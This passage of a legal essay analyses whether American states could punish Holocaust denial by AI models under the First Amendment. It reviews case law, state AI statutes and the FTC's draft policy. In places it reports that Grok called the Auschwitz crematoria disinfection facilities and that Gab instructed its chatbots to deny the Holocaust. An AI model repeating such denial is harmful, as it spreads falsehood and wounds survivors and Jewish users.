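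A tradition of banning Holocaust denial would be even harder to find. The Holocaust happened 150 years after the First Amendment was ratified, and no American state appears ever to have made denying it a crime. Lawyers might describe the tradition more broadly as punishing group libel, but the Illinois law dated only from 1917. A court that follows *Stevens* would not ask whether denial is worthless or whether a ban would do more good than harm.

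### Denial as an attack on survivors or a call to violence

The best argument for an exception is that denial is more an attack on Jews than a mistake about history. Thousands of survivors have testified to what they saw. Anyone who denies the gas chambers is calling them liars, and deniers often add that Jews invented the genocide for profit. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in a 1979 civil case. A man whose Jewish grandfather had died at Auschwitz objected to a poster that called the murder of the Jews a "Zionist swindle", and the court held that the poster's claim attacked his own personal dignity.

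An American court would probably reject the argument that Holocaust denial defames Jews or survivors, because both groups are too large. In 1952 a federal judge in New York let 15 of a department store's 25 salesmen sue over an insulting passage in a book, but dismissed the claims of 30 of its 382 saleswomen. Readers could reasonably take an insult to a small group as a statement about each member, but not an insult to the world's Jews or even to the remaining survivors. American law also does not let families sue for defamation of the dead. Survivors' dignity might count as a public interest under strict scrutiny, but that does not make a general claim about Auschwitz a libel of each survivor.

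Mermelstein's lawsuit avoided the problem because the deniers had challenged him by name. He sued for breach of contract, libel and emotional distress, among other claims. In 1985 the defendants settled for $90,000 and an apology, so no court had to decide whether the First Amendment protected them. A survivor who sued over denial addressed to the general public would have a weaker case for emotional distress. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred a large award to a dead Marine's father against a church that had picketed near his son's funeral, largely because the signs addressed public issues.

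The incitement argument is that denial is coded encouragement to hate Jews, and sometimes to attack them. That is often a fair description of denial, and the European Court of Human Rights relied on a similar view of its message in *Perinçek*. But under *Brandenburg*, speech is incitement only if the speaker intends imminent lawbreaking and the speech is likely to cause it, so propaganda that makes violence more likely over several years does not qualify. The intent requirement is a further obstacle for AI. Even if a model told an armed user outside a synagogue that the Holocaust was a hoax and urged him to go in, prosecutors would struggle to prove incitement unless someone at the company had wanted the model to do such a thing. Laws on negligence or dangerous products might still apply.

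### The denial a state could already punish

A state could let a named survivor recover damages if an AI company's model generated a claim that she had invented her past and the company was at fault, for example because it ignored her complaint. It could prosecute a user who had a model write denialist messages and sent them to a survivor with threats of violence. It could also punish an operator for deceiving customers if the operator sold schools an AI history tutor advertised as following mainstream scholarship but secretly instructed it to deny that the gas chambers existed. The state could punish denial as incitement only in the rare case where someone uses it to provoke an imminent attack.

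General laws against defamation, threats and consumer fraud already cover most cases in which Holocaust denial falls within an exception to free speech protection. A special law against only antisemitic defamation, threats or fraud would risk being struck down, because *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) limits selective bans even within an unprotected category. Grok's claim that the Auschwitz crematoria were for disinfection did not defame a living person, threaten anyone or defraud a customer, so an American state could not punish it under any of these exceptions.

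## Which rules on AI output face strict scrutiny, and which avoid it

An American state that cannot fit Holocaust denial into a category of unprotected speech still has some influence over which test a court applies, because the test depends on how a rule singles out speech. Legislators often recast a ban as a safety duty, a labeling requirement or an age limit, hoping for a more lenient test. This can work, but mainly when the new rule no longer forbids denial.

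### Content-based, viewpoint-based and content-neutral rules

Gilbert, Arizona, set different limits on different kinds of outdoor signs. People could display "ideological" signs indefinitely and political signs for months around an election. Signs directing the public to an event had to be smaller and could go up only 12 hours beforehand. Clyde Reed, the pastor of a small church without its own building, needed such signs to tell people where to find the Sunday service. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him. It held that the limits were content-based and subject to strict scrutiny because they depended on each sign's message, even though nobody had shown that the town was hostile to churches.

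A content-neutral rule applies whatever the message, like a limit on amplified music in a park at night, and normally faces intermediate scrutiny. Under *Reed*, a neutrally worded rule still counts as content-based if lawmakers cannot justify it without referring to content, or if they adopted it because they disagreed with a message. A ban on all public chatbots would therefore count as content-based if a legislature passed it because of what Grok wrote about Auschwitz.

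In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court split 5–4 over whether a funding rule excluded a subject or a viewpoint. The university paid the printing bills of student publications but refused to pay for *Wide Awake*, a Christian magazine, because it promoted a belief about God. The university thought it had excluded a subject, religion. The majority held that it had excluded a viewpoint, because the magazine took a Christian perspective on topics that other funded publications could also cover, such as racism and eating disorders. The four dissenters answered that the rule treated atheists the same way as Christians.

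The model statute is an easier case. It is content-based because it applies to one subject, and viewpoint-based because it lets an AI system affirm the Holocaust but not deny it. Even as a rule about numbers, it is one-sided, because a system that understated the death toll at Auschwitz as 100,000 would violate it, while one that overstated the toll as ten million would not.

### Whether a viewpoint-based rule can survive at all

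In 1990 several teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, burned a cross inside the fenced yard of a Black family. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols, including burning crosses and swastikas, that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" over race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court read the ordinance as covering only fighting words, which governments may punish. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the US Supreme Court struck it down anyway. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a city may ban fighting words in general but may not single out those that express ideas it dislikes. The ordinance would have let opponents of bigotry use fighting words while barring bigots from replying in kind.

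Scalia allowed some selective rules. Congress may single out threats against the president, for example, because the reasons for punishing any threat are especially strong when the president is the target. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court used similar reasoning to let states ban cross burning meant to intimidate.

Scalia also applied strict scrutiny to the St. Paul ordinance and found that a ban on all fighting words would have protected minorities just as well. Later decisions have sometimes skipped strict scrutiny. *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019) concerned a clothing brand whose name sounded like a swear word. The Court found that the federal ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks discriminated by viewpoint, and struck it down without asking whether it served a compelling interest.

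*Chiles v. Salazar*, the 2026 decision on Colorado's conversion therapy law, did not settle which approach is right. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that governments must "nearly always" abstain from viewpoint discrimination, which implies a few such rules might survive. It cited *R.A.V.* as a case where it had applied strict scrutiny, while Justice Elena Kagan, concurring, cited it as a case where the Court had refused to permit viewpoint discrimination. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, observed that once the majority had found viewpoint discrimination, it hardly discussed compelling interests or narrow tailoring, and the case was "largely over".

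If viewpoint discrimination alone makes a law unconstitutional, the state's evidence about the harm of Holocaust denial by AI models would be irrelevant, whereas under strict scrutiny the state could at least present it. A trial judge would probably apply strict scrutiny anyway, so that an appeals court would have the findings it needed whichever view it took.

### What *Chiles* adds

A state might reply that its statute forbids a false statement of fact and does not restrict viewpoints. Colorado had relied on a broad professional consensus that conversion therapy does not work and harms patients. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought a state may hold licensed professionals to such a consensus when it regulates medical treatment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, for the majority, replied that prevailing opinion cannot determine what professionals may say. He pointed out that psychiatrists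 once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Colorado's reasoning would have let a state at that time stop counsellors from affirming gay clients.

His example has less force for Auschwitz, because nobody expects historians to discover that the gas chambers were for disinfection. But the majority objected to enforced orthodoxy as well as to the risk of error. Kagan described a viewpoint-based rule as one that enables speech on only one side of an ideologically charged issue, and deniers have turned the gas chambers into such an issue. A court would therefore probably call the model statute viewpoint-based, though it would have more reason to hesitate than the justices had in *Chiles*.

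The majority gave no weight to the fact that the counsellor could still write papers defending conversion therapy, criticise the law or send clients to someone without a licence. By the same reasoning, a state could not successfully defend its statute by pointing out that anyone can find denial literature elsewhere online.

Kagan's concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, suggests how legislators might avoid strict scrutiny. She wrote that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would have raised a harder question. The Court has often relaxed its scrutiny of such laws where it saw no realistic possibility that officials were suppressing ideas. Her examples were trademarks and, perhaps, medical care. To benefit from this, a legislature would have to make its statute neutral between viewpoints.

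### Redrafting the model statute

| Form | Possible wording | Kind of rule | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy duty | "AI systems must not misstate historical facts." | Content-based, but neutral between viewpoints | Strict scrutiny |
| Duty of care | "Developers must take reasonable care to protect users from foreseeable harm." | Depends on how the harm comes about | Strict scrutiny if the message causes the harm |
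| Deception rule | "No company may mislead customers about how it has steered its AI system." | Regulates the company's sales claims | No protection for misleading claims |
| Warning label | "AI systems must carry a notice that their answers may be wrong." | Compelled commercial disclosure | The mild *Zauderer* test |
| Disclosure duty | "Developers must publish a summary of their training data." | Compelled disclosure, probably commercial | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
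| Limit for minors | "No one may offer minors an AI system that denies the Holocaust." | Viewpoint-based | Same as the model statute |

An accuracy duty is not one-sided, because it forbids exaggerating the Holocaust as well as minimising it. But it still applies to a particular subject. Kagan's more relaxed approach would be hard to invoke for history, because officials often care a great deal about the answer. For example, one state's attorney general might consider another state's textbook account of the Civil War false.

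A duty of care sounds more like product regulation. The majority in *Chiles* gave such labels little weight, writing that "The First Amendment is no word game." It relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which California used an ordinary law against disturbing the peace to punish a man for wearing a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan. The law mostly dealt with conduct, but the state applied it to him because of his words.

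The result would therefore depend on what the developer did wrong. A state could require developers to secure users' personal data without regulating any message. But if a jury made a developer pay because a reader believed output (a), the claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection, the harm would come from the message. Gorsuch noted that malpractice suits leave more room for speech than Colorado's law did, because a patient has to prove an injury and a breach of duty. A duty of care that injured people enforce by suing would be safer than one that a regulator enforces with fines, but few readers of (a) could prove an injury that American courts would recognise.

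### Colorado's duty of care and the order that suspended it

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that xAI accused the state in its complaint of making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems.

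An obvious weakness in these claims is that rejecting a loan applicant is different from answering a question about history. States have also long banned discrimination carried out through words, such as a sign reading "White applicants only". But Colorado's law exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which gave xAI some basis for calling it one-sided.

No court has ruled on any of this. The state was a reluctant defender of its own law. Attorney General Phil Weiser had called the bill "really problematic", according to xAI (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and all the parties then asked for a pause because they expected the legislature to replace the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on 27 April (US District Court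 for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The order cites the parties' agreement and the cost of litigating and does not mention the First Amendment, so it is not evidence that xAI would win.

The order's terms are unusually generous to companies. Weiser may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for an injunction. This protection is permanent for those violations and extends to any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI must file its request within 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

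Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools influence important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks this may leave some or all of xAI's claims without a provision to challenge. The state scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October, with enforcement still suspended, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

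### Deceiving customers about a model

Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection than political speech. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, partly because consumers had an interest in knowing them. Barthold counts the case among those establishing a right to receive information. In *Central Hudson* (1980), which concerned an electricity company's advertisements, the Court set out a form of intermediate scrutiny. Misleading advertisements get no protection under this test. To restrict a truthful advertisement for a lawful activity, the state must show that its interest is substantial and that the rule directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

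In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to use its power over deceptive business practices against biased AI. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft policy statement says a company could break the law by steering a model's output toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users request or reasonably expect. The law firm Spencer Fane says ordinary errors would not count, but a company that overstated its system's reliability could be liable. The draft carries out a December 2025 executive order against state laws that force companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC gave Colorado's original AI Act as an example.

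The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. EFF (2026) objected that the FTC would have to judge which outputs are accurate enough, a decision EFF considers viewpoint-based, and that letting companies escape liability with a disclaimer would make the problem worse. The objection is strong if officials start from an answer they dislike and infer hidden steering, but weaker if they start from a false statement in the company's marketing, since courts routinely decide whether a product matches its advertisements.

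A deception rule would do little to prevent Holocaust denial. Grok's Auschwitz post would violate the FTC's standard only if xAI had secretly steered Grok toward denial. Gab, which instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust, could comply by telling its customers about those instructions.

### Warning labels and disclosure duties

The mildest test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this possibility. Under this test, a state may compel a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The legal publication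 Lawfare notes that lawyers disagree about how far the test extends beyond misleading advertisements.

A notice that an AI system makes mistakes would probably pass, because it is true and concerns the company's own product. Facebook and TikTok have voluntarily directed users to a Holocaust education site, but a law requiring a link to a Holocaust museum beside every answer about Auschwitz would be harder to defend. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* when California made pregnancy centres post notices about abortions available elsewhere, because the notices did not concern the centres' own services. The museum link has the same problem, even if the museum's page is accurate. A required notice can also be too large. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up a fifth of each advertisement for sugary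 drinks.

California's AB 2013, a broader disclosure law, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the data's sources, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. According to PPC Land, the company argued that the law would compel it to speak and take its trade secrets without compensation.

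Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, in an order reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He first found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing AI models, even though they do not propose a sale. Before relying on a model's medical answers, for example, someone might want to know whether its developer had used enough medical data.

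xAI had objected that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints indirectly, by targeting their data. It cited a remark about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal pointed out that this phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He found nothing in the law itself that regulated or censored a model because of its training data. He accepted that some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but thought they were entitled to.

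Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over the milder *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he left open whether fuller evidence would show that they have little value or that the law demands too much. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

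The company appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California's response was due on 15 July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California described the disclosures as "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a brief for a more relaxed test than Bernal's, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

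Bernal's reasoning would help a state much less if the state required developers to disclose how they treat Holocaust denial. In 2024 the same appeals court sided with Musk's X in its challenge to another California law, which made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because those reports would have forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A requirement to publish a policy on Holocaust denial would be closer to that law than to AB 2013, which requires disclosures about data in general.

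### Minors, age checks and the case for more regulation

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. States may keep such material from minors, and the majority reasoned that adults have no right to avoid age checks. It therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, even though the law singled out websites by their content.

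In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It treated the law as content-neutral because the law responded to the danger that China would collect data on some 170 million American users. The government had also worried that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, a justification more closely tied to content, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concern alone.

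In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) builds on both decisions. He takes *Paxton* to mean that if a state may restrict a product or service offline, it may restrict the digital equivalent. He recommends that every chatbot require an account, check users' ages and give parents some control. Because these duties would apply to all chatbots whatever they write, he expects courts to use intermediate scrutiny and to accept the protection of children as an important interest. He compares the duties to the fence that property law may require around a swimming pool because owners must expect the pool to attract children.

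Thayer also thinks chatbots have a weaker claim to protection than social media. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks, where people debate and petition politicians. Thayer regards a chatbot as more like an interactive search engine or a child's diary than a social network. He argues that requiring an account does little harm to anonymity, because a user talking to a machine need not fear other people's disapproval.

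Barthold reads *Packingham* as protecting not only conversation between people but also access to ideas, which would include ideas from a chatbot. He considers bans on AI companions for minors content-based and expects them to fail strict scrutiny. Thayer's point about anonymity also has a problem, because people ask chatbots questions they would not ask a friend, and an account leaves a record that a court can order the company to hand over.

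In *TikTok*, the justices reviewed the law under the First Amendment and found that it passed, so Thayer goes too far when he suggests that a law aimed mainly at something other than content may escape that review altogether. His case for neutral age checks is stronger. He cites a November 2025 appeals court ruling that let Florida enforce limits on minors' social media accounts while a challenge continued. If the courts ultimately uphold those limits, a similar rule for chatbots would have a good chance of surviving.

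None of this would justify a ban on AI Holocaust denial for minors. *Paxton* relied on states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from children. No state has a similar power over opinions about history, and the Court held in *Brown*, the video game case, that governments have no general power to restrict the ideas children may be exposed to. Thayer's comparison with offline businesses supports the same conclusion, since a state could not stop a bookshop from selling a denier's book to a 15-year-old. He advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions where they can.

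### Buying AI without Holocaust denial

Governments have much more freedom when they choose what to buy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality". The order cites as a problem a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images, an apparent reference to Google's Gemini. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that should not distort a model's answers.

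In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies should also obtain basic documents about a model, such as its acceptable-use policy, and give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the terms may have to pay for the removal of its system.

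The order would be viewpoint-based and probably invalid if it applied to the general public, but it is much safer legally as a purchasing rule, because an agency has to decide what kind of answers it wants from its own tools. A state could likewise buy an AI history tutor for its public schools on condition that it never presents Holocaust denial as true. The contract could exempt fiction and rebuttals, set an acceptable error rate, and require regular testing.

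The state could not use the contract to control what the company offers everyone else. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition that Congress had placed on groups funded by a federal programme against HIV. The condition required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court rejected it because it governed the groups' beliefs outside the funded work. The company might still apply the state's specification to its public model because maintaining two versions is expensive, but that would be its own decision, provided the contract left it a real choice.

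### Official pressure

An official can also try to change a model without any rule or contract. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last when asked to compare the past five presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might violate the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal documents about how the companies trained their models and chose their answers. His legal theory was poor, because a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and offering an opinion does not by itself deceive customers. A company might still change its model to avoid a long investigation.

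*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) limits this kind of pressure. After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their links with the National Rifle Association. The NRA also alleged that she had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to stop supporting it, but may not coerce them into suppressing it. Courts look at the official's wording and power, whether the company saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

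A governor could therefore call Grok's Auschwitz post disgraceful and ask xAI to prevent another, but she could not threaten the company's unrelated permits. Bailey's letters are closer to a forbidden threat because he had the power to investigate and cited a law he might enforce. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the Texas attorney general's investigation of Media Matters. He had demanded records from the group after it reported that X had placed advertisements beside Nazi posts. The judges thought he was probably retaliating for the reporting, so a demand for documents can itself violate the First Amendment.

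EFF fears that the FTC's draft statement would invite the same kind of pressure, since a vague standard lets officials make threats without having to win a case. Suing afterwards may not help much. When the NRA's lawsuit returned to the lower courts, an appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Government pressure on developers over Holocaust denial might never be challenged in court. Most developers do not want their models to deny the Holocaust and would have little reason to fight an official who asked them to prevent it. A user who objected to the change would have to show, under *Murthy v. Missouri*, that the government caused it and that the company would not have made the same decision anyway.

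## What would count as a compelling interest

To show that the model statute serves a compelling interest, the state would have to prove that Holocaust denial by AI models causes a real problem. Judges seldom dispute that the state's aim is important, but states have much more trouble proving that the problem is real.

### What California could not prove about video games

The best guide to the standard of proof is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), on California's limits on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, said the state had to show an "actual problem" and that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it. A year later, in *Alvarez*, on false claims about military medals, four justices asked for a "direct causal link" between the restriction and the injury it was meant to prevent.

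California admitted it could not show such a link between the games and harm to minors. It argued that legislators may predict harm from competing studies, as the Court had let Congress do in a case about cable television. Scalia replied that the Court had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule in the cable case. Under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

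California relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Nearly all of it showed correlation rather than causation, and the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that violent games affect children about as much as television violence does, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and from a picture of a gun. California had not restricted any of these, so the Court doubted that it was really pursuing the aim it claimed.

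The games industry's voluntary ratings already kept most violent games away from unaccompanied children. Scalia wrote that the state had no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of further progress. The same reasoning could count against the model statute, because most developers already train their models not to deny the Holocaust.

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, voted against California but disagreed with much of this. He objected only to the law's unclear wording and warned the Court not to assume that a new technology is just like an older one. A state defending a law on AI would quote him. Scalia answered that the studies covered the new technology and still failed to prove the harm.

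A footnote in Scalia's opinion is more troubling for the state. In it, he lists problems that he says governments cannot address by restricting expression, some of them "surely more serious" than violent games. The first is "the problem of encouraging anti-Semitism". He cites the Supreme Court's 1977 Skokie ruling, which decided only that Illinois had to either review an order against the Nazi march promptly or suspend the order. The remark was not necessary to the decision in *Brown*, so it does not bind other courts, but five justices signed the opinion.

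### Preventing antisemitic violence

No court would doubt that preventing violence is a compelling interest. When the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups in 2010, it called fighting terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order". But the law covered only help that people gave to such groups or coordinated with them, and the majority stressed that people remained free to praise the groups independently.

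Some antisemitic killers have been Holocaust deniers. In 2009 James von Brunn, who had written for years that the Holocaust was a hoax, shot and killed a guard at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington. Ten years later a gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. He had begun his livestream by saying he thought the Holocaust never happened. Someone who believes Jews invented a genocide for money has a reason to hate them, and a popular chatbot could spread that belief widely.

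These cases do not show that Holocaust denial led either man to kill. Both held many other antisemitic beliefs, and Germany's ban on denial did not prevent the attack in Halle. Barthold points out that because many people use chatbots, some suicides will follow chatbot use even if the chatbot had no influence. Some future attackers will likewise have asked a chatbot about the Holocaust. The state would need evidence that the answers made attacks more likely, and nobody appears to have measured this.

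Even good evidence of harm might not be enough to justify a ban. In *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985), a federal appeals court struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography that showed the subordination of women. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted the city's premise that such images contribute to lower pay, assault and rape, but he reasoned that they did so by changing what viewers thought, which only showed their power as speech. He observed that Hitler's speeches had changed how some Germans saw Jews, and that the First Amendment protects antisemitic speech too. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1986 without giving reasons.

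If Easterbrook is right, proof that chatbots persuade people to deny the Holocaust would not help the state much. Scalia was slightly more encouraging in *Brown*, writing that proof the games made children aggressive "would at least be a beginning".

### The dignity and safety of Jews and survivors

The state's best precedent is *R.A.V. v. St. Paul*, the cross-burning case. The city said its ordinance protected the basic human rights of groups that had long suffered discrimination, including their right to live in peace where they wished. The Supreme Court did not doubt that these interests were compelling, although it struck the ordinance down.

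The Court was less sympathetic to dignity alone. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), it struck down a ban on signs criticising a foreign government near that government's embassy. One argument for the ban was that it protected the dignity of foreign diplomats. The Court thought a dignity standard would be too subjective, because it would allow speakers to be punished for how their words made an audience feel.

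In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses a more demanding idea of dignity, which is a person's standing as an equal member of society, not their feelings. Members of a vulnerable minority need to be able to go to work, to school or to the shops without expecting exclusion or violence. Waldron argues that hateful posters and pamphlets undermine this assurance and show bigots that others share their views. He compares the damage to air pollution, to which each car adds only a little. He is therefore most concerned with published material that stays visible, not with passing insults.

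Waldron's argument fits Grok's Auschwitz posts quite well, because they were public and widely seen, and came from a product of one of the world's best-known companies. A Jewish user could reasonably have wondered whether that company, or anyone else on X, regarded the murder of her relatives as an open question. The model statute also covers private conversations with a chatbot, which have much less effect on anyone's standing because nobody else sees them and they aren't evidence of what the neighbours think.

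Ronald Dworkin, another philosopher, objected that a democracy can fairly impose its laws on bigots only if they were free to speak against those laws first. This objection has less force for a model, which is not a citizen and has no laws to obey, but it still applies to people who want to use a model to make their case. A judge would object, more practically, that Waldron's argument is philosophical and the state needs data. Researchers could survey Jewish Americans before and after an episode like Grok's about how secure they feel. Without such evidence, the state can use the comparison with pollution to explain how denial might do harm, but it can't show that denial has done so.

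In *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989), the law professor Mari Matsuda starts from the experience of the targets of racist speech. She describes people who suffer fear, nightmares and high blood pressure after racist abuse, and who leave jobs or homes to avoid more of it. Easterbrook's objection largely doesn't apply to her argument, because this harm doesn't depend on persuading anyone. A survivor who asks a model about Auschwitz and reads that the gas chambers were for disinfection could suffer this harm even if nobody else sees the answer.

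Matsuda's argument conflicts with a different rule against punishing speech for its emotional effect, which the Court applied in *Boos*. She also proposed to punish only messages of racial inferiority that are aimed at a historically oppressed group and are persecutory, hateful and degrading, so a calm statement about disinfection, as in output (a), might not qualify. In 1989 federal judge Avern Cohn struck down the University of Michigan's code against discriminatory speech. He later added that reading Matsuda's article earlier would have sharpened his view of the issues, but he did not change the result.

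### An accurate public record

The Supreme Court has never held that a government has a compelling interest in what the public believes about history. It came closest in *Alvarez*, where Justice Kennedy accepted that the government had compelling interests in the integrity of military honours but found no evidence that false claims like Alvarez's had reduced the public's respect for the Medal of Honor. In 2016, a federal appeals court treated Ohio's interest in protecting elections from lies as compelling, though it struck down the state's law. Holocaust denial differs from election lies because voters have to decide by a fixed date, while people can learn about the Holocaust at any time.

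The best reason to extend the interest to history is that the last survivors are dying, so younger people will depend more on archives and on software that summarises them. Many already know little about the Holocaust. The Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for survivors, polled 1,000 adults in each of eight countries in November 2023 for its *Cross-Country Holocaust Survey* (2025). More than one in five French adults had not heard of the Holocaust or were not sure whether they had.

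That is a real problem, but it is ignorance rather than denial. France had already been punishing denial for 33 years at the time of the survey. ChatGPT was only a year old, so chatbots are an unlikely cause. Better teaching is a more obvious remedy. The interest also has no clear limit, which was Kennedy's worry about punishing lies in *Alvarez*. In a 1945 case about a union organiser, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "our forefathers did not trust any government to separate the true from the false".

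### Protecting children

Courts readily accept the well-being of minors as a compelling interest. The Supreme Court did so in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), but it still struck down a federal ban on indecent telephone messages because the ban also kept adults from hearing them. A state could argue that children are less able to check a chatbot's answers and more likely to trust them, especially when they use it for homework.

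*Brown* makes this argument hard to win, because the Court said states have no general power to keep ideas from children. It found no tradition of restricting children's access even to violent stories, and gave the example of Hansel and Gretel, who kill their captor by baking her in an oven.

California at least had studies of children. The main experiments on chatbots and false beliefs recruited only adults, so a state would have to guess how a 12-year-old would respond.

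### Resisting foreign propaganda

Courts have accepted this interest in speech cases, even under strict scrutiny. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court in Washington upheld a ban on election spending by most foreigners because the country has a compelling interest in keeping them out of its self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed the next year without an opinion. In December 2024, a federal appeals court held that the law forcing the sale of TikTok would survive strict scrutiny, partly because China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court later upheld the law without relying on the fear of manipulation.

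*Lamont*, the case about the *Peking Review*, limits the state's interest. Lamont wanted to read the magazine and knew where it came from. The state's argument is therefore strongest when a foreign government secretly controls a source that readers think is independent.

Chinese models are the obvious candidates. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, tested chatbots for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so 53 per cent is not the rate at which they repeated propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent Chinese,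 Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the AI summaries above some search results warranted more caution.

Neither test was about Holocaust denial, and the chatbots best known for producing it come from American companies. This interest might support a law against secret foreign control of AI models, but it has little to do with the model statute.

### How often models deny the Holocaust

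Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how often AI models produce Holocaust denial in ordinary use. The available evidence consists of examples, tests of how well models respond to antisemitism, and a few public failures.

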